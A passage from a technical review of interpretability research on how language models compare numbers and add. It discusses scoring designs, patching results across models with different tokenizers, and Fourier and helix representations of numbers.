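The score runs from −10 to 10 instead of −1 to 1, and P(4) has a net weight of +4 whichever units digit the model would write next. For start years from 94 to 98, even a perfect model could not get a positive score, because the valid endings all begin with 9 and at least as many invalid endings do too.

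### What each redesign stops testing

The two-step score keeps the original question but combines two computations. A head may matter for the tens digit and have no role in the units digit. An edge's estimated effect on the combined score is the sum of its effects on the two steps, so this difference can be lost in the total. It is better to report the two parts separately as well.

Other designs avoid the second step by changing the question. The table uses the start year 1842 where possible.

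| Redesign | Suitable models | What it stops testing |
|---|---|---|
| Score only the tens digit | Single-digit | Whether the model separates 43 from 41 |
| Supply the tens digit and score the units | Single-digit, Llama 3 | The choice of decade |
| Use the two-step score | Single-digit | Nothing in the original choice, but it mixes two computations |
| Have the model write a three-digit token | Llama 3 | The completion of a year whose century is given |
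| Ask a yes-or-no question | All | The production of a larger number |

Scoring only the tens digit is the simplest change. For a start year in the 40s, the score could be P(5 to 9) − P(0 to 3), leaving out 4 because whether it is correct depends on the units digit. A model could then do well by copying the tens digit and promoting larger ones, without using the units digit. The score also fails for start years in the 90s, because no tens digit is larger than 9.

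Comparing two prompts can recover some of the information this score loses. Nine valid endings start with 4 when the start year is 1840, but none do when it is 1849. If the model gives 4 a much lower probability after 1849 than after 1840, the first step uses the units digit of the start year. Patching could then show which components carry information about that digit to the first step.

The second design extends the prompt by one digit, to "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 184". The valid answers are 3 to 9. This also solves the problem with Llama 3, whose tokenizer splits the start year into 184 · 2 and often produces a single digit after a three-digit token. Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral could all answer the same prompt with one digit token. The prompts must repeat the start year's tens digit, because every digit would be valid after 185, and must exclude start years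 ending in 9, which leave no valid answer.

This design reduces the task to comparing two single digits, so it can't show how a model combines tens and units. It also rules out a direct comparison with GPT-2 on the same prompts, because GPT-2's tokenizer would encode the final 184 as one complete token, causing much the same difficulty that Llama 3 has with 16.

Llama 3 can produce a whole three-digit number as one token, so three-digit numbers give the closest equivalent to the original task. After "The price ranges from $ 342 to $", there are 657 valid tokens, from 343 to 999. However, the token 120 could be the beginning of 1200, which is also above 342. The prompt has to rule out longer numbers, or the researcher has to check that no digit follows.

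Llama 3 needs a two-step score when the prompt omits the end year's century. After "from the year 1842 to the year", the first number token contains the century and the decade, so 185 stands for the 1850s. If the model writes a four-digit year, the valid probability is P(token above 184) + P(184) × P(digit above 2, given 184). This formula has the same structure as the one for single-digit models, but the first step has hundreds of possible tokens instead of ten.

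A question such as "Is 1842 greater than 1835?" works with every tokenizer, because the answer is a word. Both numbers are in the prompt, so the model only has to compare them, whereas in the original task it has to retrieve one number and spread probability over all the larger ones. A circuit for the question might therefore share only the comparison step with GPT-2's circuit, or share nothing with it.

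Published work has used the original prompts and direct questions about two numbers. Cacioli, for example, asked Llama 3 which of two numbers was larger. The tens-only, units-only, two-step and three-digit designs are possibilities that follow from the tokenization rules.

### Corrupting one digit at a time

In a model that tokenizes each digit separately, the 01 corruption changes both of the year's last two digits, from 1 · 8 · 4 · 2 to 1 · 8 · 0 · 1, so it can't separate their effects.

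Separate corruptions for the two digits solve this:

| Start year in the corrupted prompt | Positions changed | What it is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| 1801 | Tens and units | The complete comparison |
| 1802 | Tens | The path from the start year's tens digit |
| 1849 | Units | The effect of the units digit on the first output digit |
| 1840 | Units | The comparison of units after the model has written 4 |

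The usual corruption, which changes the start year to 1801, is also weak in the second step. It works in GPT-2 because it favors early endings that are wrong for 1842. But once the prompt continues to 184, every units digit is valid for a war that began in 1801. If the model spreads its probability evenly, the digits 3 to 9 get 0.7 and the digits 0 to 2 get 0.3, so the corrupted score is +0.4. In GPT-2 it would normally be well below zero. The higher score reduces the denominator of the faithfulness formula and makes the result less reliable. Changing the start year to 1840 is better for this step because it makes 1 and 2 valid in the corrupted prompt.

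Circuit-finding methods can also lose the distinction between digits, because they usually treat a connection between two components as the same edge at every position and add up its effects. Haklay and colleagues point out that positive and negative effects at different positions may cancel, and that many small effects may outrank one large effect. They measured both problems in GPT-2 small on a task about names. Allowing effects to cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% when they used the same method on different subsets of the data.

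Cancellation is a risk when a number is spread over several positions. A component might raise the score when it processes the tens digit and lower it when it processes the units digit. An automatic search that adds the two effects could miss that component.

Haklay and colleagues' alternative estimates the effect of each edge at each position, including the connections through which an attention head reads from other positions. On the original greater-than task in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary ones and were about as faithful. Haklay and colleagues used 500 prompts to find the circuits and another 500 to test them.

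The method also handles prompts of different lengths by grouping tokens into labeled spans. For greater-than, the researchers put the first two digits of the start year in one span and the last two in another. They also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to propose spans. Without further information, it put all four digits in one span, and the resulting small circuits were less faithful, though larger ones did better. When told which positions most affected GPT-2's answers, it split the year in half, as the researchers had. A study of Gemma 2 or Qwen 2.5 could give the tens and units digits their own spans.

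### Greater-than circuits in five models

Hanna and colleagues looked for greater-than circuits in models with different tokenizers as part of their 2025 study of ten language tasks. They used base models from the Llama 3, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo families. They ranked edges with a slope-based method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, using 500 examples per task and their usual threshold of 85% faithfulness.

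Before searching for circuits, they checked whether the models could do the task:

| Model | How it splits numbers | Greater-than accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Up to three digits | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Single digits | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Single digits | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Single digits | 1.00 |
| OLMo 7B | Learned from text frequency | 0.87 |

(The paper's list of models gives Qwen 2 7B, while its accuracy table gives Qwen 2.5.)

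OLMo, whose tokenizer works most like GPT-2's, had the lowest accuracy. Irregular splits of some years could be the reason, but OLMo was also well behind the other models on two tasks without numbers. It scored 0.55 on questions about the colors of objects, where the others scored at least 0.88, and 0.42 on tracking which box contains an object, where they scored at least 0.77. It is therefore at least as likely that OLMo had the lowest accuracy because it is a weaker model in general.

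The meaning of the accuracies for Qwen, Mistral and Gemma is less clear. The paper gives one formula for all five models, the sum over two-digit endings above the start year minus the sum over the rest. Llama 3 has a token for each of those endings, but Qwen, Mistral and Gemma don't, because they tokenize each digit separately. The paper doesn't explain how the formula applies to them, and its appendix on accuracy defines only what counts as a correct answer. The released code would be the place to check.

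If the start years run up to 98, as in the original data, an accuracy of 1.00 makes both ways of scoring only the first digit unlikely, unless the researchers left out the years that those scores get wrong. Counting the first digit once per ending would fail for 94 to 98, about 5% of the possible start years, and the tens-only score would fail for all of the 90s. The researchers may have used a two-step score or changed the prompts. Until this is clear, the study can't be taken as evidence that Gemma 2 uses a known circuit to compare complete two-digit numbers.

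The circuits reveal little about the comparison. Every circuit for every task included all of a model's MLPs. This agrees with the importance of MLPs in GPT-2's greater-than circuit, but it was also true for subject-verb agreement, so it isn't specific to numbers. Hanna and colleagues also averaged the overlap between tasks over the models, which hides any difference between Llama 3 and the single-digit models. They were studying whether grammar and reasoning tasks use separate parts of a model, not how models process numbers, so they didn't need to explain what each component computes.

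### Why Llama 3 scored both 0% and 100%

Both studies tested Llama 3 8B, and both describe prompts that end after the century. Their results probably differ because they define accuracy differently.

Hanna and colleagues count a prompt as correct if the model gives more total probability to the right tokens than to the wrong ones, ignoring other tokens such as whitespace. They chose this definition because several of their tasks have no single correct answer, and a model may reasonably give much of its probability to words that are neither right nor wrong. Haklay and colleagues don't state their definition, but they attribute the failure to the whitespace that Llama 3 outputs, so they seem to require the most likely next token to be a valid year.

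The same output can produce both results. Suppose, as an invented example, that Llama 3 is given a prompt with the start year 1842 and assigns a probability of 0.95 to whitespace, 0.03 to the endings 43 to 99, 0.01 to the endings 00 to 42, and 0.01 to everything else. The most likely output is whitespace rather than a year, so the model fails on Haklay and colleagues' measure. It passes on the other measure because the valid years have three times the probability of the invalid ones. If this happened for every prompt, accuracy would be 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second.

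In that case, Llama 3 has some preference for later years even when the prompt ends in the wrong place. But a circuit for this preference would explain only how the model distributes 4% of its probability. In the example, the probability difference is 0.02. If the corrupted prompt gives −0.03, a circuit that scores 0.0125 has a faithfulness of (0.0125 + 0.03) / (0.02 + 0.03) = 0.85, which meets the threshold even though the model almost never writes a year. Papers should therefore report faithfulness alongside the raw scores and the total probability of all year tokens.

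Haklay and colleagues measure faithfulness mainly by checking whether the circuit's most likely token matches the full model's. On these prompts, a circuit could pass that test by predicting whitespace, without comparing numbers.

Hanna and colleagues were more cautious with arithmetic, looking for a circuit for short problems such as 25 + 3 only in Llama 3, because the task is "highly sensitive to tokenization" and can't easily move to other models. Llama 3 represents each answer as one token, which suits methods that examine a single prediction. The arithmetic circuit didn't overlap especially strongly with the greater-than circuit, even though both tasks involve numbers. This is weak evidence for separate mechanisms, because the greater-than prompts, as described, don't fit Llama 3's tokenizer the way the arithmetic prompts do. A fairer test would compare the arithmetic circuit with one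 for a three-digit greater-than task.

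## Comparing two numbers in Qwen, Llama 3 and Gemma 2

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) looked for the same comparison circuit in six models from three families. They used yes-or-no questions, which work with any tokenizer. In four Qwen models, they traced the answer to a few attention heads past the middle of the network. They found no clearly separate group of heads in Llama 3 or Gemma 2, and concluded that models can do a task equally well with different mechanisms.

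### Prompts and patching

The prompts have the form "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". A model passes a prompt if it gives the correct token, "Yes" or "No", a higher logit (the raw score it converts into a probability) than the other. The six models passed between 98.1% and 99.8% of 1,000 random prompts.

For the patching experiments, the answer to every clean prompt was Yes. Swapping the two numbers gave a corrupted prompt with the answer No. The swap keeps the positions aligned under every tokenizer. Bhardia and colleagues ran each model on the corrupted prompt, restored one component's activity from the clean prompt, and calculated

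effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the logit of Yes minus the logit of No. An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean result completely.

### The circuit in Qwen2.5-3B

At the last position of the prompt, two heads in layer 24 had the largest effects, 0.37 for head 24.5 and 0.20 for head 24.7. The next largest effect was 0.07. The same two heads also had the largest effects for two-digit and eight-digit numbers.

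Bhardia and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the output of both heads, the first component separated the Yes prompts from the No prompts. The two groups were also clearly separated along the first two components of the vectors entering layer 25, but not of those entering layer 24. When they added multiples of the first component to a head's output, the model's preference for Yes over No shifted roughly in proportion, and its answer often flipped.

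Path patching traced the circuit back to head 20.12, which had an effect of 0.15 through head 24.5 and 0.10 through head 24.7, more than any other sender. To trace the circuit forward, Bhardia and colleagues measured how strongly each MLP neuron's output directly favors Yes or No. Neuron 9475 in layer 30 favored Yes most strongly and received its largest contribution from head 24.5. Neuron 8338 in layer 31 favored No most strongly and depended mainly on head 24.7. The researchers therefore describe head 20.12 as a branching point, with one path leading to Yes and the other to No.

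They also argue that the layer 24 heads create the greater-than signal rather than amplify an existing one. The evidence for this is weak. Principal components show only the largest sources of variation, so the comparison could already be present in a direction with less variation. A trained probe would be a better test. The contribution from head 20.12 also suggests that some of the relevant information exists before layer 24.

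### How similar the other Qwen models are

The table gives the two highest-scoring heads in each model for four-digit numbers. The last column shows where the Yes and No prompts first separate along the main components of the residual stream.

| Model | Top head | Next head | Ratio | Separation at the input to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5 (0.371) | 24.7 (0.204) | 1.8 | Layer 25 of 36 |
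| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.1 (0.317) | 17.11 (0.277) | 1.1 | Layer 18 of 28 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.5 (0.332) | 23.0 (0.168) | 2.0 | Layer 23 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.15 (0.217) | 20.1 (0.126) | 1.7 | Layer 19 of 28 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 15.4 (0.232) | 13.21 (0.090) | 2.6 | Layer 13 of 32 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 25.8 (0.083) | 38.14 (0.070) | 1.2 | Layer 18 of 42, partly |

(The text of the paper names head 18.5 for Qwen2.5-7B, but the table of scores and the figure captions give 18.15.)

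In Qwen3-1.7B, the model most similar to the 3B model, head 15.9 feeds into both main heads, with effects of 0.25 and 0.15, and depends on head 13.11. The Yes and No paths are less clearly separated than in the 3B model. Head 17.11 contributes most to the main Yes neuron, but the figure for the main No neuron shows head 17.9, which isn't one of the two main heads.

The evidence covers less of the circuit in the other two Qwen models. The strongest connection between heads in Qwen2.5-7B has an effect of only 0.06. In Qwen3-4B the strongest is 0.02, but the listed connections involve head 22.6, although head 22.5 has the top score. Either this is a misprint or the researchers traced the wrong head. They report neuron results only for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B. The late heads therefore recur in all four models, but there is evidence for the branching structure in only two of them.

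### Llama 3 and Gemma 2

In Llama 3 and Gemma 2, the Yes and No prompts are already separated several layers before the top-scoring head. Bhardia and colleagues infer that these heads pass on a signal that other components created. They say they didn't use path patching or study individual neurons in these models because no head stands out sharply from the rest. They acknowledge that a circuit could exist in a form their methods miss.

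The scores support the description of Gemma 2 as lacking a prominent head, since its top three heads score between 0.068 and 0.083. They don't support that description of Llama 3, whose top head, 15.4, scores 2.6 times as high as the next one. This is the largest ratio in the table. The ratio is 1.7 in Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers did analyze further, so head 15.4 would have been a reasonable starting point for path patching in Llama 3. The early separation distinguishes Llama 3 from the Qwen models, which also have a prominent head.

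Even for Gemma 2, the result is more about attention heads than about circuits in general. If late MLPs made the comparison, as they do in GPT-2 small, ranking the heads wouldn't reveal it.

Tokenization can't explain which models gave similar results. Qwen and Gemma 2 both split numbers into single digits, yet their results differ, and Gemma 2's resemble those of Llama 3, which uses multi-digit tokens. Cacioli also found a difference that doesn't match the tokenizers. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 could report whether a number had one digit or more, but Llama 3 and Mistral couldn't, although Mistral also uses single-digit tokens. These model families also differ in training data, training methods and architecture. Because Bhardia and colleagues tested only one multi-digit model, their results can't show how much tokenization contributes.

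### How many digits the task requires

The same prompts work for all six models but don't pose the same problem to each. Suppose both numbers are drawn independently and uniformly from 1000 to 9999. Their first digits match in 1/9 of pairs, so comparing the first digits is enough to determine the larger number in the other 8/9. Llama 3's first token contains three digits and has 900 possible values, so comparing the first tokens is enough in 899/900 of pairs.

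| Digits used from each number | Comparisons decided | Accuracy when guessing the rest |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8/9 (88.9%) | 94.4% |
| First two | 89/90 (98.9%) | 99.4% |
| First three (Llama 3's first token) | 899/900 (99.9%) | 99.9% |

Qwen and Gemma 2 scored at least 99.7%, so they must use more than the first digit. But their scores don't show that they can use the third and fourth digits. A model that used only the first two would make five or six errors in 1,000 prompts on average. These models made two or three, and a difference that small could be chance.

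Llama 3 could have answered almost every question by comparing the first token of each number, since only about one pair in 1,000 would share its first token. It still made 19 errors in 1,000 prompts, so nearly all of them must have occurred on pairs where the first tokens were enough to decide the answer.

By the same calculation, the first digit decides 8/9 of random comparisons for a single-digit model, whether the numbers have two, four or eight digits. A model that relies mostly on the first digit would therefore give similar patching results at all three lengths, as Qwen2.5-3B does. These results are little evidence of how Qwen2.5-3B compares numbers that start with the same digit.

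Bhardia and colleagues report that patching the position of the most significant digit affects the answer in every model. In Llama 3, however, that position holds three digits, so the effect of the patch depends on the tokenizer. For example, the corrupted prompt "Is 3519 > 7264?" reverses the order of the numbers in the clean prompt. In Qwen, restoring the first digit at an early layer changes the first number to something like 7519, so the second digit decides the comparison with 7264. In Llama 3, restoring the first token produces 7269, so the last digit decides.

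A better set of prompts would have four equal groups, based on the first digit where the two numbers differ. For example, 4731 and 8206 differ in the first digit, while 4731 and 4738 differ only in the last. Llama 3 would still need only the first token of each number for the first three groups, but it would need the second token for the fourth group.

### Does the signal represent the comparison or the answer?

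The first number is larger in every clean prompt, where the answer is Yes, and smaller in every corrupted prompt, where the answer is No. The direction that separates the two sets of prompts could therefore represent either the order of the numbers or just the word the model is about to write. Steering can't show which, because pushing a model toward Yes would have the same effect in either case.

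Adding questions with "<" would distinguish heads that represent the order of the two numbers from heads that represent the answer. In "Is 1987 < 1923?", the first number is larger but the answer is No. If a head represents the order, its output should resemble its output for "Is 1987 > 1923?". If it represents the answer, its output should resemble its output for other prompts whose answer is No.

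An older study of a single-digit model separates comparisons from the final answer more successfully. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied Alpaca 7B, a version of the first Llama model trained to follow instructions. They asked it to say yes only if a price lay between two amounts, with all three values below 10 dollars. Alpaca answered 85% of these questions correctly.

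Wu and colleagues tested whether the model checks the two limits separately, using distributed alignment search. This method learns which directions in a model's vectors correspond to a proposed variable. It then copies the values along those directions from one prompt to another to see whether the answer changes as the proposed algorithm predicts.

For example, suppose the limits are 3 and 8 dollars. A price of 2 dollars fails the lower limit and a price of 9 dollars fails the upper one, so both answers are No. Copying only the result of the lower-limit check from the 9-dollar prompt into the 2-dollar prompt should change the answer to Yes, because both checks now succeed. Copying a signal for the final answer would leave the answer at No, because both prompts have that answer.

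The predictions based on limit checks matched Alpaca's behavior at least 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for random directions. Predictions based on the midpoint of the price range, or on the range as a whole, peaked at around 72%. This is good evidence that Alpaca represents the result of a comparison separately from its answer. However, the method learned a matrix with 16.8 million entries, which gives it a lot of freedom to find directions that fit. The study also doesn't explain how the model gets from individual digits to the result of each check.

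### Where Qwen2.5-7B makes the comparison

In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of how a model that tokenizes each digit separately compares two numbers. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct one worked example followed by a prompt such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". The model answered correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers.

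Their explanation has four steps:

1. By layer 13, the vector at the last digit of each number contains the size of that number along a single direction.
2. Head 14.14 copies the size of the first number to the last digit of the second. There it adds to the size of the second number along a nearly perpendicular direction, so the two sizes act as coordinates on a plane.
3. Neurons in MLP 14 respond to limited regions of this plane. Some compare the numbers only within a certain range, while others detect the range itself.
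4. Neurons in MLP 15 combine these partial results and write the position of the larger number along one direction.

Patching experiments support most of these steps. In one, the clean prompt contained 60 and 10, and the corrupted prompt contained 3 and 10. Patching in activity from the clean prompt made the model answer 3, not 60. The patch had transferred the information that the first number was larger, and the model then took the first number from the corrupted prompt.

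The table shows how often each patch made the model write the complete number that the clean prompt's comparison would select. The columns separate prompt pairs that differ in the first number from pairs that differ in the second.

| Activity replaced | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| Size direction at the first number, layer 13 | 94% | not tested |
| Size direction of the second number, layer 13 | 0% | 78.5% |
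| Plane containing both sizes, layer 14 | 81% | 94% |
| Comparison direction after layer 15 | 100% | 65% |
| Complete vector at the second number, layer 13 | 0% | 11.5% |

The last row shows how single-digit tokens can distort a score. Scoring only the first output digit gives 98% for the second number instead of 11.5%. In one example, the corrupted prompt contained 55 and 33, the clean prompt contained 55 and 70, and the patched model wrote 30. The 3 came from the corrupted prompt, while the 0 came from the patch, because the vector it inserted at the final digit also represented the 0 of 70. Patches limited to the size directions avoided most of these mixed answers.

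Hindupur and colleagues identified 12 neurons, six in each of the two MLPs, that matter for changes to either number. Holding these neurons at their corrupted values greatly reduced the effect of patching the plane. But the experiments mainly show that this route is sufficient to change the answer. The researchers don't claim it is necessary, because the model may have other ways to compare the numbers.

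The direction for the first number calls for particular caution because it was found with distributed alignment search, which can discover shortcuts that a model doesn't normally use. Patching this one direction worked 94% of the time, while patching the complete vector at the same place produced the right complete number in 0.3% of cases. The complete vector may carry other information that interferes with the answer. Separate evidence from head 14.14 and the MLP neurons makes a pure shortcut less likely.

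In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the result of the comparison is available at the second number after layer 15. Bhardia and colleagues found their main head for Qwen2.5-7B later, in layer 18, at the last position of the prompt. On this account, that head may fetch a result that already exists elsewhere rather than compute it. Hindupur and colleagues found a similar arrangement when they asked for the largest of three numbers. The model checked at both the second and the third number whether that number was the largest so far, and a head in layer 20 then attended from the last position to the largest number.

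The two studies used different prompts and different versions of the model, so this connection is an inference. A researcher could test it on a yes-or-no prompt by patching the activation at the second number's final digit just after layer 15 and checking whether the output of head 18.15 changes.

The sequence also resembles the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small. In both models, attention brings the first number to a later position, and MLP neurons, each with a limited pattern, combine to make the comparison. This is the best evidence so far that this general design can occur with single-digit tokens. But GPT-2's heads write something close to the token for the start year, while the Qwen head writes the number's size along a line.

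Findings also appear to conflict on whether models use the order of numbers internally. Removing the two main ordered dimensions from GPT-2 barely affected its performance, while changing a single ordered direction in Qwen usually reversed the answer. But these experiments test different things. A model with several mechanisms for computing an answer may still perform well after one is removed, yet change its answer when a researcher alters the information in that mechanism.

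Hindupur and colleagues chose pairs with different first digits, at least ten apart, so that the first output token would reveal which number the model had selected. Their patching results therefore don't explain how Qwen decides between 43 and 41. Qwen answered all such pairs correctly, but comparing units digits may require additional components.

### When a model has the comparison but gives the wrong answer

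The result of a comparison can be readable from a model's internal state without determining what the model writes. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models to compare a number in scientific notation with one in ordinary notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. They trained linear classifiers to read the result from the model's vector at the end of the prompt.

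| Model | Correct answers | Correct classifier predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8% | 98.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0% | 98.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% |

Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, regardless of its value. Yuchi and colleagues report that the models were 100% accurate when both numbers used the same notation. The classifiers worked for models with either kind of tokenizer, but they are probes, so they can't show whether the model uses the comparison. The same limit applies to the early separation of Yes and No prompts in Llama 3 and Gemma 2. That separation may be the start of the computation that produces the answer, or a parallel result that the top heads never read.

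*Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs*, a blog study of Gemma 2 2B, describes a similar failure on prompts close to those of Bhardia and colleagues. For whole numbers of equal length, the model was right 99% of the time when the answer was Yes and 74% when it was No. For decimals with the same number of digits, it was right 100% of the time when the answer was Yes and 5% when it was No. The correct answer was easier to read from the layers just before the last one than from the last layer itself. Replacing the output of the last MLP with that of the previous layer's MLP improved accuracy, as did switching off 50 of the last MLP's 9,216 neurons.

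The blog post is based on about 15 hours of research, and its results need independent replication. They don't contradict the 99.8% accuracy of the larger Gemma 2 9B. They suggest that a circuit for a yes-or-no task may include a general preference for Yes unrelated to numbers, so studies should report accuracy separately for Yes and No.

The blog also found that the direction separating Yes from No is somewhat different when the two numbers differ in length than when they have equal length. In Gemma 2, a longer whole number always has more tokens, so the model could compare lengths without comparing digits. Bhardia and colleagues used only pairs of equal length, so this shortcut could not work in their experiments, and they did not study it.

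Close comparisons may also depend on rough cues. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 and Olmo 3 on questions such as whether 110 cm is larger than 1.2 m. Accuracy fell sharply when the quantities were nearly equal. For metric lengths in Qwen3-4B, two cues (which numeral was larger and which unit was larger) accounted for 82% of the variation in the model's preference, while the exact ratio of the quantities accounted for 69%.

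For quantities within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the figures were 76% and 2%. The 2% makes the contrast look larger than it is, because the ratio hardly varies within such a narrow range. But Sasaki and colleagues also changed the internal directions that correspond to the two differences, and the model's answers shifted as predicted. Units make this task harder than comparing plain numbers, so the model may not use the same cues to compare 1923 and 1987. Nearly equal plain numbers still need a separate test, because two random four-digit numbers share their first two digits in only one of every 90 prompts.

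## Fourier features and the trigonometric account of addition

A model can often compare two numbers using only their approximate sizes, but adding them requires more precision. Researchers have found that several models get this precision from Fourier features, which are parts of a number's vector whose values repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Models that split numbers into digits also seem to have these features, but there is much less evidence that they use them to add.

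### Adding on a dial

On a dial with ten marks, numbered 0 to 9 and spaced 36 degrees apart, 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180 degrees. The two angles add up to 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72 degrees. The mark at 72 degrees is 2, the last digit of 7 + 5. The dial can't show the rest of the answer because 2, 12 and 22 share the same position.

If a dial makes a full turn every 100 numbers, each step is 3.6 degrees, so 7 is at 25.2 degrees and 5 is at 18 degrees. Adding these angles gives 43.2 degrees, the position of 12.

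The slow dial alone would be enough if the model stored angles perfectly. But an error of 9 degrees shifts the slow dial by two and a half numbers, so the answer could be anything from 10 to 14. On the fast dial, the same error is only a quarter of a step, so the nearest mark is still 2, and 12 is the only number from 10 to 14 that ends in 2.

A model can store a position on a dial as two values, the cosine and the sine of the angle. For a number n and a period T, the angle is 2πn/T. Adding these values for two numbers doesn't add their angles, however. The points for 7 and 5 on the fast dial add up to a point in the direction of 216 degrees, halfway between them, which is the mark for 6. To add the angles, a model needs products, as in

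cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

or some approximation to them. The residual stream only adds vectors, so this work would fall mainly to the MLPs. The trigonometric account of addition therefore makes two claims: that the model stores numbers as angles, and that some of its components combine those angles. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

The usual way to look for periodic codes is to put the embeddings of the tokens 0, 1, 2 and so on in order, and treat each coordinate as a series of values. A discrete Fourier transform splits each series into waves of different periods. Combining the strength of each wave across all coordinates gives a spectrum. A peak at period 10 means that the embeddings have a strong component that repeats every ten numbers.

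### Rough size and exact remainder in GPT-2 XL

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024; a different team from the Zhou and colleagues who compared numeral systems) studied GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The team fine-tuned the model on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", and it then answered 99.74% of new questions correctly.

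The numbers ran from 0 to 260 so that no sum exceeded 520, which the paper gives as the largest number GPT-2 XL represents as one token. *bpe blues +* gives the limit as 361. The figures probably differ because the blog put a space before each number, and GPT-2 has separate tokens for numbers with and without a space.

The researchers applied the logit lens after every layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the model's top prediction was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right answer. They then applied the lens to individual components for the sum 15 + 93 = 108. Some components raised the scores of numbers near 108, while others raised the scores of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by some number. For example, the MLP in layer 33 promoted even numbers, and the attention output in layer 40 had its strongest waves at periods 5 and 10. The five strongest waves in the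 final scores were enough to identify 108.

Zhou and colleagues filtered out these waves to test whether the model needs them. The filter makes the smallest change to a component's output that removes the output's effect on the number scores at the chosen periods. They classed waves with periods above about 10 as slow and the rest as fast.

| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
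|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

These accuracies show that the MLPs supply most of the information about the size of the answer, since removing slow waves from attention made almost no difference. The paper attributes the exact remainder mainly to attention, but the evidence for this is less clear. Accuracy was 78.4% without the fast waves from attention and 27.1% without those from either attention or the MLPs, so the MLPs must also contribute a good deal.

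The model's errors fit this account. With low-frequency Fourier components removed from the MLPs, the model got the last digit right but was off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100. With high-frequency components removed from attention, it was off by less than 6.

The periodic code comes from pretraining on text. GPT-2 XL trained on addition from random starting weights reached 94.4% accuracy, with no periodic peaks and errors of at most 2. GPT-2 small trained in the same way reached only 54%, but it reached 100% in all five runs when its number embeddings were taken from the pretrained model and kept fixed.

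Fine-tuning could have created a mechanism that the original GPT-2 XL doesn't have, so the researchers also examined GPT-J and Phi-2 without fine-tuning, giving each model four solved examples in the prompt. Both models showed peaks near periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in their last 15 layers. The researchers didn't repeat the filter experiment on these models, so the causal evidence is limited to the fine-tuned GPT-2 XL.

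### The helix in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the same encoding in models not fine-tuned for addition. They gave GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all 10,000 addition problems with two integers from 0 to 99.

They described the vector of a number a with one straight line and four circles:

h(a) = C · B(a)

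B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

B(a) has nine entries, and the matrix C maps them into the model's much larger space. The researchers fitted C by linear regression. A line combined with a single circle is a helix, so they call the whole structure a generalized helix. They chose the periods 2, 5 and 10 because GPT-J's spectrum has peaks there. They added 100 partly because the spectrum also had a strong component at that period and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

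They used patching to test whether GPT-J relies on the helix. They ran the model on a sum with a different first number, replaced the vector at that number with the fitted vector for a, and measured how much the logit of the correct sum rose. The table gives the largest average rise at any layer.

| Replacement vector | Rise in logit | Share of full effect |
|---|---|---|
| The model's actual vector for a | 8.34 | 100% |
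| Helix | 7.21 | 86% |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 82% |
| Nine largest principal components | 6.13 | 74% |
| Ninth-degree polynomial | 3.09 | 37% |

The comparison with principal components is the most impressive, because the helix captures more of what matters for addition even though nine principal components capture as much of the variation in the vectors as any nine directions can. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. Removing the helix directions from the vector harmed the model about as much as removing the whole vector.

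The helix does not fully describe how GPT-J stores numbers. It did worse than principal components on integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0.

### From two helices to their sum

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds in four steps:

1. The vectors at the two numbers contain a helix for a and a helix for b.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position of the prompt.
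3. MLPs 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b.
4. MLPs 19 to 27 convert this helix into scores for the answer tokens, with help from a few heads.

They call this the Clock algorithm, after a mechanism Neel Nanda and colleagues found in a one-layer transformer trained on addition with a fixed modulus.

The evidence for the second step comes from patching attention heads. Patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 heads had 84% of the effect of patching all of them, and 11 of the 20 mainly carried the helices for a and b. For the later steps, the researchers fitted a helix for a + b to the vectors at the last position. At some layers, patching in this nine-term fit worked better than patching in 27 principal components. The outputs of MLPs 14 to 18 increasingly resembled the helix for a + b, and from MLP 19 on, more of each MLP's effect went directly to the answer.

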